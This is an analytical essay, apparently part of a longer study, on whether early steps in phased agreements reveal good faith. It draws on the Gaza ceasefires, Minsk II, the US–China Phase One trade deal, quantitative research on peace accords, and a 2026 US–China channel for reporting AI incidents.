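An early exchange can leave one side with little to offer or withhold in the next phase. Under the January 2025 ceasefire, Hamas held back 59 hostages, up to 24 of whom Israel believed were alive. Under the October ceasefire, it released every living hostage within days. Israel also gave up something it could not easily recover, since many of the prisoners it freed had been convicted of killing Israelis. But it kept troops in Gaza and still controlled what entered the territory.

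Hamas's main remaining bargaining power was its weapons, which the second phase required it to surrender. A leadership that planned to fight again would refuse to hand them over, but one that was ready for peace might also refuse while Israeli troops remained, because without them it could do little to make the troops leave. Hamas's delay in disarming is therefore weaker evidence of its intentions than it would have been if Israel had already withdrawn.

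A clearer agreement could have divided the exchange into matching parts. For example, Israel might have left one district each time inspectors confirmed that Hamas had cleared another of weapons and tunnels. A third party could also have stored the weapons for a trial period, so that Hamas's first step was not final. The July deal included part of this idea, since the committee would take custody of the weapons.

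No wording in the agreement could have preserved the leverage Hamas had from the hostages once it released them. The best substitute was pressure from an outside power, and AsiaOne reported that Israel let the stabilisation force in only after months of American pressure. Naming a guarantor in a treaty does not ensure that it will keep pressing both sides equally hard. The problem was worse in Ukraine, because Russia was both a signatory and the separatists' protector.

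### Vague gates

If a gate is vague, each side can claim that it has met its conditions and that the other has not. The January 2025 agreement let the first phase's terms continue while negotiators worked on the second, but did not settle who would decide whether the talks were still viable. Hamas argued that the truce had to continue. Israel said it could return to fighting after day 42 if it judged the talks ineffective. When the agreement collapsed, both could therefore claim to be following it.

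The October plan had a similar gap. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), to which the plan is annexed, ties Israel's withdrawal to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization". Israel, the stabilisation force, the guarantors and the United States would agree on these later. Hamas therefore accepted the first phase without knowing how much disarmament each stage of withdrawal would require, and without a vote on those terms.

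Later changes to the Ukrainian ceasefire showed that clearer rules can help. In July 2020 the two sides agreed to detailed rules that banned sniper fire and reconnaissance raids, restricted return fire and required commanders to discipline violators. Recorded violations fell from about 300,000 in 2019 to about 135,000 in 2020, and most of the 2020 violations came before the new rules took effect. The rules brought several months of relative calm before violations increased again.

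The political dispute was harder to resolve. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed that special status take effect provisionally on election day and become permanent once the OSCE had judged the elections free and fair. This gave one gate a clear condition and made the OSCE responsible for deciding whether it had been met. Ukraine accepted the formula in 2019, but protests followed in Kyiv, and Ukraine and Russia still disagreed about who would control the border during the vote.

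Negotiators often have to accept vague wording to get an agreement at all. Allan describes Minsk II as an attempt to "paper over yawning differences". If the mediators had insisted on a precise order of steps, Russia or Ukraine would probably have refused to sign, and the fighting around Debaltseve might have spread. A vague agreement can be worth having to pause a war, but its failure is weaker evidence about either side's good faith, because the two sides may never have accepted the same obligations.

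### Armed groups outside the deal

A party to a ceasefire may not control everyone who can break it. Political scientists call groups that use violence to wreck a settlement "spoilers." After Minsk II, the leader of Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist militia, rejected the agreement and reserved the right to keep fighting. Other groups may simply have their own priorities. In January 2025, Israel said the deal required Hamas to release Arbel Yehud, a civilian woman, before a group of female soldiers. Hamas released the soldiers first. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate group, was holding Yehud. Israel kept displaced Palestinians from returning to northern Gaza for about two days until mediators arranged her release.

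Blaming the other party for violence by outsiders can reduce trust far more than the evidence justifies. In the earlier example, exploitative states carried out one step only 20% of the time, and a breach of that step reduced trust from 0.40 to 0.04. Now suppose that outsiders also cause violence half the time, whatever the parties intend, and that observers cannot tell who was responsible. An observer who allows for this should reduce trust only to 0.28 after an attack, while one who blames the other party for every attack would still reduce it to 0.04. Outsiders also make the test less useful, because even two well-meaning parties would complete it without violence less than half the time.

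In 2002 Kydd and the political scientist Barbara Walter argued that extremist attacks are most likely to destroy a peace process when the other side thinks the moderates are strong enough to stop them, because the moderates then appear unwilling to do so. Governments may face the same suspicion over AI companies they do not fully control.

However, a party can use this uncertainty as cover. On 19 October 2025, Israel said militants had killed two of its soldiers in Rafah, and it responded with strikes that killed dozens of people. Hamas said it had lost contact with its fighters there months earlier. That may have been true, since Israel controlled the area, but Hamas would have had reason to say the same if it had ordered the attack. Russia went further and denied being a party to the Ukrainian conflict. Its ambassador signed Minsk II, but none of the agreement's 13 points assigns Russia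 an obligation by name.

A better agreement could list the groups each party must answer for and specify what that party must do after an attack, such as sharing information, making arrests or handing over weapons. Inspectors can check those actions more easily than they can establish who ordered the attack. The agreement could also require a joint investigation before either side retaliates, which would reduce the spirals of mistaken retaliation that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. But the agreement could not give Hamas control over fighters it had lost touch with, or force Russia to admit that it controlled the separatists.

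## The US–China Phase One trade deal of 2020

In January 2020, the United States and China signed a trade deal called Phase One. Further agreements were supposed to follow, but the deal set no date or condition for starting the next phase. It left even more open than the agreement between Israel and Hamas, who had accepted a second phase without settling its terms. Over the next two years, China bought 57% of the American exports it had promised to buy. It did better on promises it could keep by changing a rule. The United States and China never agreed on a Phase Two.

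### What the two sides promised

The deal paused a trade war that had begun with American complaints about Chinese industrial policy. In 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology and stole trade secrets by hacking. The USTR imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of American trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

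The 96-page Phase One agreement covers intellectual property, technology transfer, farm trade, financial services, currency, purchases and dispute resolution (Zhou and Gao, *US-China Phase One Deal*, 2020). China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. It also promised to protect trade secrets better, stop pressing companies to transfer technology, and open its farm and financial markets further.

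The United States conceded much less. It cut one tariff from 15% to 7.5% and suspended another that had not yet taken effect, according to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025). It kept most of its other tariffs.

### Disputes without a judge

Under the deal, a government with a complaint had to take it to an office inside the other government. The United States opened its office on 14 February 2020, the day the deal took effect (USTR (2020)). Officials were to meet every month and deputy ministers every quarter, according to FreightWaves' *White House forms China trade deal watchdog office*. If the two governments had not settled a complaint after 90 days, the complaining government could choose and impose a proportionate penalty. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) calls this process "unilateral".

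The agreement also limited retaliation. A government could not respond to a penalty it believed was imposed in good faith, and if it believed the penalty was in bad faith, it could only withdraw from the whole agreement. Each government judged the other's good faith for itself, and the process produced no shared finding of fact. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work suggests that rivals need such a finding to stop one mistaken accusation from leading to another.

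### How much China bought

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked China's purchases every month. *Here's How Much China Has Bought From the U.S.* (Bown, 2020) compares Chinese customs data on imports and US Census Bureau data on exports with the annual targets, prorated by month. Verification was easy because both governments already published trade figures.

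China's purchases totaled $288.8 billion against a target of $502.4 billion, as The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. This was slightly less than the $302.4 billion China would have spent by repeating its 2017 purchases for two years, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

| Category | Promised increase over two years | Share of total target met |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | $32.0 billion | 83% |
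| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| All | $200.0 billion | 57% |

USTR counts differently but gets nearly the same result. It puts the total commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, so China met about 59% of the target.

The shortfall was visible by October 2020, when China had met only about a third of that year's goal, according to an estimate by Bown in Fortune (2020). If the agreement had included a gate, the parties could have used this information to renegotiate the targets or stop, but Phase One continued to the end of 2021.

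### Regulatory promises

China's record was better where it could comply by issuing a rule or a licence. In October 2020 the US government reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade. China also amended its patent law that month to allow longer patents for some drugs, as the deal required. In finance, it relaxed some limits on foreign ownership and licensed a few American firms.

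Some of these promises required little of China. It agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, but not to approve them. The Congressional Research Service notes that foreign card companies still needed a Chinese partner in a market controlled by a state monopoly.

The ban on forced technology transfer was potentially much more important, but China had always denied forcing anyone, so it could claim to comply from the first day without changing anything. Officials can also press a company privately, and the company may keep quiet to protect its business in China. This made the ban much harder for outsiders to verify than soybean purchases, even though it mattered more to the original dispute.

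### Why Phase Two never came

The Chinese government locked down Wuhan eight days after the signing. The pandemic soon stopped most international travel, and tourism counted toward the services target. The pandemic also worsened relations between the two governments, and in July 2020 Trump said he was not thinking about a second phase. But a Peterson Institute report found that the pandemic caused only part of the first year's shortfall, according to Fortune (2021).

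The targets also depended on millions of private decisions. China's government can tell a state trading company to buy soybeans, but it has much less control over which car a family buys or where a student enrols. Both governments acknowledged in the agreement that buyers would decide on commercial grounds.

Tariffs made American goods less attractive to those buyers. Most of the tariffs on both sides stayed in place after the deal, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China* (2022) points out, although both governments granted exemptions. Trump had said at the signing that he would keep the American tariffs as leverage and remove them after Phase Two. This gave China a reason to negotiate, but it also meant China's exporters got little relief in return for what their government did in Phase One.

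The negotiators had also left the hardest issues for last. Phase One did little about subsidies and favours for state-backed firms, which were among the main American complaints. China would have had to change how it runs its economy to settle them, and no evidence from the first phase suggested that it would. By May 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, was saying that China would not significantly change its subsidy policies, according to World Trade Scanner's *US to Lower Tariff on China under Trump Xi Trade Deal* (2026).

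### Inability or unwillingness?

Trade figures look the same whether a government was unable or unwilling to meet a target. The two were especially hard to tell apart in this case because the target was so large, requiring China to buy about two-thirds more than it had in 2017.

The United States had chosen a target that China would probably miss whatever its intentions. Suppose again that prior trust is 0.40, and that a trustworthy state meets such a target only 20% of the time and an exploitative one 5% of the time. A state that misses the target then has a 0.36 chance of being trustworthy, so the failure barely changes the estimate. Success would have raised it to 0.73. With an easy step, by contrast, failure changes the estimate much more than success does.

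The details offer a few more clues, though they point in different directions:

- **Other suppliers.** China's total goods imports fell by only about 1% in 2020 and rose by about 30% in 2021. The country was still buying, so the pandemic alone cannot explain the shortfall in goods. The Congressional Research Service lists Chinese efforts to diversify suppliers of food and energy among the causes, which suggests some unwillingness.
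- **State buyers.** Farm purchases came closest to the target, and state companies do much of that buying. But state companies also dominate oil and gas imports, and energy had the worst record. Oil prices collapsed in 2020, so each barrel counted for less towards a target set in dollars.
- **Aircraft.** China kept Boeing's 737 MAX grounded for nearly all of the two years. That was a government decision, but two fatal crashes had given it a serious reason.

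The most likely explanation is a mixture. China probably could have bought more than it did and probably could not have reached $502 billion.

A better design could have made the evidence clearer. The targets could have covered things a government controls, such as state orders, licences and its own tariffs, instead of what its citizens choose to buy. They could also have been quantities instead of dollar values, so that a fall in prices would not look like a breach. The agreement required both sides to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed compliance, but it had no formula for adjusting the targets.

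Even full compliance with Phase One would have revealed little about Phase Two, because a government determined to keep its subsidies could still willingly buy American soybeans, especially if that delayed the argument about subsidies.

### What each government says about the other

The US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a formal investigation of China's compliance on 24 October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended. USTR said China "appears not to have lived up to its commitments" on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and finance, as well as purchases. It gave figures only for the purchases and asked the public for concrete examples of other breaches. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that USTR's notice did not mention the deal's own dispute process.

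China disagrees on nearly every point. In an April 2025 white paper, its government said that it had scrupulously honoured Phase One and that the United States had failed to meet its obligations. Its complaints included tighter American export controls and sanctions on Chinese companies.

The investigation had produced no finding by May 2026. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and *US Section 301 trade probes loom over fragile China truce* (Dress and Hubacker, 2026) reports that this significantly weakened his leverage over China. A finding against China could also justify new tariffs under a different law. The American government therefore has a reason to find a breach whether or not the evidence is strong, just as China has a reason to deny one.

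### The truces of 2025

American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods passed 100% in April 2025. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to reduce them, and in August the United States extended its suspension of the higher tariffs until 10 November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). The two governments agreed on a one-year truce in the autumn, but the Phase One investigation continued.

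Accounts of the new truce differ. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Bloomberg Law's *China Seeks to Extend US Trade Truce, Sets Limit on 301 Tariffs* (2026) described a suspension of some of these controls until November 2026, which China could quickly reverse.

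Short truces limit each side's risk, as Schelling's instalments did. But the threat of higher tariffs makes these truces a form of strict reciprocity, so keeping one is weak evidence of good faith.

### The Board of Trade

At talks before their leaders' summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade, a standing body to manage trade between them. Greer had already described it as established in June. China's commerce ministry gave the details in Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Each country will cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. They will make the cuts at the same time, once both have finished their domestic legal procedures. A working group on agriculture will first meet by the end of the year. The summit also endorsed the AI incident channel.

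The governments extended their truce only until 10 January 2027. The ministry said this would give both sides time to assess how well they had carried out their existing arrangements before deciding what to do next. The process it described resembles a good-faith test, although neither government has published a standard for passing it.

The board avoids some of Phase One's problems. Tariff cuts are government decisions, so a failure to make them is easier to interpret than a shortfall in private purchases. Making the cuts simultaneously also avoids an argument about who goes first. But the United States wants the board to focus on trade in non-sensitive goods (USTR), so even a perfect record there would provide little evidence of how either country would act on subsidies or advanced technology.

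Purchase targets have also returned. The White House said in May 2026 that China had agreed to buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, with a smaller amount due in 2026. These purchases would be in addition to the 25 million tons of soybeans a year that China had already promised to buy. China's public statements did not give the $17 billion figure, and its commerce ministry spoke only of "guiding" targets, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国采购美国农产品进度缓慢* (2026).

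By mid-November China was close to its soybean target, but its purchases of other American farm goods from January to September totalled $7.2 billion, the lowest for those months since 2019. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) reports that China said further purchases depended on the tariff cuts agreed in September, which were still pending. The United States warned China to honour the truce.

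This shortfall is easier to interpret than the one in 2020–21, because China has stated a condition for buying more. If the tariff cuts take effect and purchases stay low, China's explanation for the shortfall will look weak. China sets its own duties on American farm goods, so it could remove part of the obstacle without waiting for the United States.

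## What larger samples of agreements show

The trade deal, the nuclear freezes and the ceasefires are single cases, and more than one explanation fits each. Researchers have compared dozens of agreements, mostly accords meant to end civil wars, and find that peace lasts longer when the parties carry out more of what they promised. But few of these studies test whether parties that carry out the first step go on to carry out the rest, and research on treaties suggests that high compliance with easy obligations may be weak evidence of good faith.

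### The Peace Accords Matrix

Much of the evidence comes from the Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame. It tracks 51 types of provision in 34 comprehensive accords, for up to ten years each (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015, *Annualized Implementation Data on Comprehensive Intrastate Peace Accords, 1989–2012*). An accord counts as comprehensive if the major parties took part in the talks and the talks covered the main issues in dispute, according to Dambanemuya, Joshi and Horvát, in *Network Perspective on the Efficiency of Peace Accords Implementation*.

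Each year, researchers score every provision from 0 (no implementation) to 3 (full implementation). An accord's implementation rate is its total score divided by the highest possible score. *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* (Mac Ginty, Lee and Joshi, 2019) gives the example of Sudan's 2005 accord, which had 22 provisions on democracy, human rights, the rule of law, security and governance. Together they could score up to 66 points. They scored 33 in the first year, a rate of 50%, which rose to 56% in 2006.

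These rates cover whole accords, so they don't show how much each side did, which a state testing the other side's good faith would need to know. A rate of 50% could mean that both sides did half of what they promised, or that one did far more than the other.

The signatories returned to armed conflict within ten years in 10 of the 34 cases. In *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, Quinn and Sharif (2022) report that three out of four stayed at peace, and note that this is better than many people believe. Results are worse in a broader set of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019), a review of the statistical research, reports that only 58% of those ended the violence for at least five years. Parties that can negotiate a comprehensive accord probably have better prospects from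 the start.

### Implementation and lasting peace

Joshi and Quinn (2015), in *Implementing the Peace*, found that peace lasted longer the more of an accord the parties carried out. This was true both between the signatories and between the government and rebel groups that had not signed.

Mac Ginty and colleagues estimated the size of the link between implementation and the duration of peace for 23 of the 51 types of provision. They report that each extra percentage point of implementation increases the duration of peace by 9%. However, the 9% is the fall in the risk of renewed conflict at any given time, which is what their formula calculates. By their coefficients, peace lasts about 4% longer for each extra point.

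Even the smaller figure is hard to believe when applied over a wide range of rates. It implies that peace would last almost eight times as long at a rate of 75% as at 25%, which is a lot to conclude from ten failures. In the paper's own, more cautious comparison, the chance of durable peace is at least twice as high at 75% as at 25%. Higher rates probably do go with longer peace, but how much longer is very uncertain.

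Peace may also make implementation easier, since a government can hardly reform its courts or resettle refugees during a war. Mac Ginty and colleagues reply that implementation continued in all but two of the accords, even where fighting resumed. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the fighting could still have slowed implementation.

The text of an accord seems to reveal less than what the parties do afterwards. Dambanemuya and colleagues compared the nine accords with the lowest implementation rates to the nine with the highest, and found no significant difference in their patterns of provisions. A comparison of eighteen accords could easily miss a real difference, though, and other researchers have found that agreements covering more subjects last longer.

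### Does one year predict the next?

*UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation*, by Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis, comes closest to testing whether early compliance predicts later compliance. It analyses 251 yearly observations from 30 accords. The previous year's implementation rate helped predict the current year's rate in every version of the model.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rate is cumulative. A prisoner released in the first year still counts as released in the second. If the parties reach 60% in one year and then do nothing more, the rate will normally still be 60% a year later. The first year's rate would predict the second's almost perfectly, even though cooperation had stopped. A better test would be whether parties that took many new steps in one year also took many in the next.

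Accords that start well do not always keep progressing. Within five years, the parties in El Salvador and Mozambique had carried out most of the provisions that Mac Ginty and colleagues studied. In Papua New Guinea, implementation progressed early and then levelled off, while in Bangladesh it advanced quickly for two years and then stalled. Fast starts are also fairly normal. Kane cites research by Ottmann and Vüllers in which parties carried out up to 60% of their political, economic and territorial power-sharing provisions in the first year.

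How long an observer should wait depends on what the war was about. Quinn and Sharif found that when the parties had fought over control of the central government, conflict most often resumed in the first year. When they had fought over territory, it most often resumed after five years, often because of a failure to carry out long-term policies on autonomy. A one-year early phase could therefore expose many of the failures that follow wars over government but miss most of those that follow wars over territory.

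### Steps before the first election

The first election after a civil war is dangerous because the loser may go back to fighting. *Sequencing the Peace* (Joshi, Melander and Quinn, 2017) examines what the parties to comprehensive accords signed between 1989 and 2012 did before that election. It looks at three accommodation measures: forming a transitional power-sharing government, releasing prisoners of war and granting amnesties.

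Elections could help keep the peace if the parties had carried out such measures before the vote, but renewed violence was much more likely to follow if they had not. Kane adds that the model's predicted chance of ten years of peace was highest when elections came after accommodation.

This is the clearest evidence in the peace-accord studies that the order of steps matters. It supports delaying an election until the parties have completed certain measures. Kane also describes Keels's finding that changing the electoral laws before the vote substantially reduced the danger.

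It is less clear whether the early steps revealed anything about the parties' intentions. Accommodation may work by making defeat less frightening, since a losing party with an amnesty and a share of power has less reason to fight. Prisoner releases and amnesties are also among the provisions that parties most often carry out, so they may be weak tests of good faith even if they make the election safer.

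### Costly military provisions

In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) studied 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 in which former enemies promised to share or divide military power, for example by merging their forces. Peace was significantly more likely to last when the parties fully carried out those promises.

Hoddie and Hartzell explain this result with the theory of costly signals. A party that carries out a military provision compromises on its original war aims and risks a revolt by its own supporters. The risk of revolt may be the same for trustworthy and exploitative parties. Giving up separate forces is more informative, because a party that plans to cheat later will need them.

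Later studies disagree about which provisions matter. Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) examined 83 partial and comprehensive accords and found that peace lasted longer when the parties carried out military and territorial provisions. Carrying out political provisions, such as sharing cabinet posts, had no significant effect. Parties carried out political provisions more often, and Jarstad and Nilsson suggested that these required less sacrifice and therefore did less to show commitment. This fits the idea that passing a test is weak evidence of good faith when insincere parties can easily pass it too.

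But Ottmann and Vüllers tested the same ideas in 2015 with new data and found that carrying out political power-sharing did help peace last. Kane concludes that the effect of political power-sharing remains hard to identify. The theory gives good reason to expect more from military steps that require sacrifice, but the evidence does not yet show that they predict lasting peace better than political ones do.

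### Verification and dispute resolution

In *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords*, Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty (2017) studied three safeguards that might help an accord get implemented: transitional power-sharing, procedures for resolving disputes, and verification. They found that accords with these safeguards were implemented more fully. A summary by the website E-IR puts the increase at more than 47%, but it also misstates Hoddie and Hartzell's result, so the figure may be unreliable.

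In 2019, the same three researchers studied how long peace lasted after an accord. Surprisingly, among accords with similar implementation rates, those with working verification had shorter periods of peace. One possible explanation is that verification helps mainly by raising implementation, so comparing accords with equal implementation hides that benefit. Negotiators may also demand more verification when they expect trouble.

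Verification can also expose bad faith, or create the appearance of it. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge thought UN officials were watching its disarmament closely while ignoring fake disarmament by its opponents. It stopped cooperating eight months after signing the 1991 accords. An effective test of good faith will sometimes end an agreement, so the duration of peace is a poor measure of how well verification works.

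Kane describes a 2010 study by Mattes and Savun that found clearer benefits in 51 civil war settlements. War was less likely to resume when the agreements reduced uncertainty, particularly when the parties reported their own military strength and a third party could check the reports. These provisions resemble the INF Treaty's declarations and baseline inspections.

Fortna's study of 48 ceasefires from interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997 is closer to great-power relations. According to Kane, she found that peace lasted longer with outside guarantees, international monitors or troops, and buffer zones. She found no similar effect for arms control provisions or for withdrawing forces from the ceasefire line. The measures linked to longer peace keep armies apart or let others see what they are doing, so they may have prevented accidents and surprise attacks without revealing much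 about either side's intentions.

### Leaders' promises

Prorok and Cil (2022), in *Cheap talk or costly commitment?*, avoided one weakness of the Peace Accords Matrix by scoring governments and rebel groups separately. They compared what each side did under agreements from 1989 to 2014 with what its leader had said in public. Sides whose leaders had publicly committed to peace were significantly more likely to make progress in carrying out the agreement. This held for difficult provisions, and even when the other side had not reciprocated.

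Prorok and Cil argue that a leader who breaks a public promise loses support. Yoder is less hopeful about promises of restraint between states. Both could be right, because a civil war leader's followers must live with the results if fighting resumes, while voters in a great power may hardly notice a broken promise to a rival.

The Lusaka Protocol of 1994, an accord meant to end Angola's civil war, shows why a mediator might want a leader to endorse an agreement publicly. The rebel movement UNITA had officially endorsed the accord and improved peacekeepers' access to its territory. The American envoy, Paul Hare, still doubted UNITA's commitment and kept asking its leader, Jonas Savimbi, to endorse the accord in public. The accord collapsed in 1998, so the early steps had been a poor guide to UNITA's commitment.

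Parties may also comply because they fear the consequences of stopping. *The Implementation of Peace Agreements Following Civil Wars and Post-Conflict Outcomes*, a University of Maryland dissertation, argues mainly that bargaining continues after the signing and that both sides keep implementing the agreement as long as non-compliance would hurt them. By this argument, rebels especially should keep enough military strength to threaten a return to war.

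This advice conflicts with Hoddie and Hartzell's account, in which compromising on military power convinces the other side. Following it also makes compliance weaker evidence of good intentions, as strict reciprocity does.

### Why high compliance with treaties can mislead

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In the 1990s some scholars concluded that punishment was seldom necessary, and that most breaches came from unclear terms or a lack of capacity to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged this view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that governments mostly choose to join treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway.

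This is a selection problem because the states in a treaty differ from those outside it before the treaty has any effect. Suppose 95% of signatories follow a rule, compared with 50% of other states. The treaty appears to raise compliance by 45 percentage points, but if 90% of signatories would have followed the rule anyway, it has raised their compliance by only 5 points.

Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They expected deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement because states usually gain more by cheating on them. The first phase of a phased agreement is often shallow by design, so a perfect compliance record in that phase may not show that states would comply with deeper commitments later.

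Political scientists tested the selection problem on a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, but members can delay accepting it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced their behaviour.

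Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) re-examined the evidence. Her statistical model accounted for hidden differences between countries that accepted the rule and those that did not, such as a government's determination to keep payments open. She concluded that these differences explained much of the compliance and that the commitment itself had little effect.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They objected to the assumptions in von Stein's model and instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed. By this method, selection accounted for only a small part of the difference in behaviour. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract governments that are likely to comply and make them more likely to do so.

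The dispute was about whether treaties change behaviour, but a state running a good-faith test mainly wants to predict it. If von Stein was right, accepting Article VIII was a useful sign of a government's intentions, because less willing governments stayed out. If Simmons and Hopkins were right, some governments complied partly because they had signed, so their compliance revealed less about what they would do without a similar commitment. In both cases the evidence concerns the same obligation over time, so it does not show that a government that keeps its payments open would also accept a harder obligation.

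### From confidence-building to arms limits

There seems to be no large statistical study of whether confidence-building measures lead to later limits on weapons. Rivals have made few agreements of either kind, and the best-known sequence, from Helsinki to the INF Treaty, is hard to interpret because Gorbachev's rise could explain both steps after Helsinki.

The closest evidence again comes from civil wars. Kane cites two studies in which parties that had signed a partial agreement, or an agreement about the negotiating process, were more likely to succeed in later mediation. This suggests that a limited first agreement can lead to a larger one. But the studies concern signing agreements, which requires much less than complying with them, and parties already moving towards peace would be more likely to sign both the limited agreement and the larger one.

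*Implementing Peace Agreements in Civil Wars* (Stedman, 2001) suggests that confidence-building works only in some conflicts. It summarises a project that studied 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1997 in which outsiders had a prominent role. Confidence-building could succeed when fear was the main problem, but when some parties also wanted to exploit the others, outsiders had to deter or compel those parties.

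The project also found that observers could judge how difficult a case would be before implementation began. The main warning signs were groups willing to use violence against the agreement, neighbouring states that supported those groups, and valuable goods such as gems or timber that could pay for a war. Early compliance is useful evidence only if it improves on a forecast made from facts like these. The studies of implementation account for some facts of this kind, such as the length of the war, but do not report how much the early steps improve the forecast.

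### What the samples cannot settle

The hardest problem is that the same political will can cause both early compliance and lasting peace. Mac Ginty and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the parties' willingness. A made-up example shows how much this could matter:

| | Willing parties | Unwilling parties |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all accords | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing the early steps | 90% | 30% |
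| Chance of lasting peace | 90% | 50% |

In this example the early steps have no effect on peace. Yet peace lasts in 80% of the accords where the parties complete those steps and in 55% of the others, because willing parties are more likely to complete them. A government could still use early compliance to predict peace. But if outside powers pressed every party into completing the early steps, the success rate among those that complied would fall from 80% to 70%, the average for all accords.

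Researchers cannot easily separate these effects, because they do not know real governments' types as Yoder and Haynes knew their players' types.

The samples also omit failed talks. The Peace Accords Matrix does not include cases where two sides tried a first step, lost trust and never reached a comprehensive accord. It also leaves out partial accords, so it usually omits deals that settle easy matters first and postpone the main dispute, as many phased agreements do.

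Selection can even reverse a result. Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty found in 2017 that peacekeeping was associated with lower implementation. Maekawa and colleagues controlled for more of the features that make a conflict difficult and found that larger UN missions were associated with slightly higher implementation. Their model predicted an implementation rate of 69.6% without UN personnel and 71.0% with a large deployment. They warn that this difference may understate the benefit, because the UN tends to go to the hardest conflicts and may encourage parties to sign accords that are too ambitious to carry out.

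Finally, civil wars differ from rivalries between great powers. The parties to a civil war usually have to live under one government afterwards, and rebels who disarm may lose their only protection. This may make civil wars harder to settle. Kane cites Barbara Walter's finding that between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of conflicts between states but only 20% of civil wars.

In the hardest cases Stedman describes, peace succeeded only when a major or regional power believed its own vital interests were at stake. Great powers face a different difficulty, because no stronger state can enforce their agreements. The United States and China could ask a third party to inspect or mediate, but it could not compel either of them to comply.

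## Incident reporting: the US–China AI channel of 2026

On 26 September 2026, the United States and China announced an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This is the clearest candidate for an early step on AI between the two countries. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it would test good faith only if each government had promised to report its incidents and the other could sometimes detect a failure to report. The published terms do not commit either government to reporting its incidents.

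### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The meeting achieved little, but that was weak evidence of bad faith because the two sides had come to discuss different things.

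That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either government, since neither had an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). This time trade negotiators did most of the coordinating, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters. The commentary called this practical because the trade teams already met often, but predicted that the talks would lean towards trade issues such as export controls. In July,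 *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended leaving export controls out of the talks and sending technical experts along with senior officials.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for eight hours, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). The United States proposed the channel, an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent spoke afterwards of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view of the main risks, including runaway AI agents (agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own) (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

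Two days before that meeting, CNN reported the kind of error a channel might help with. According to Huxiu's summary, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot in the spring to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst caught the mistake. Huxiu suggests that the story led to the agreement, but the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue four months earlier, and neither government's announcement mentions the ship.

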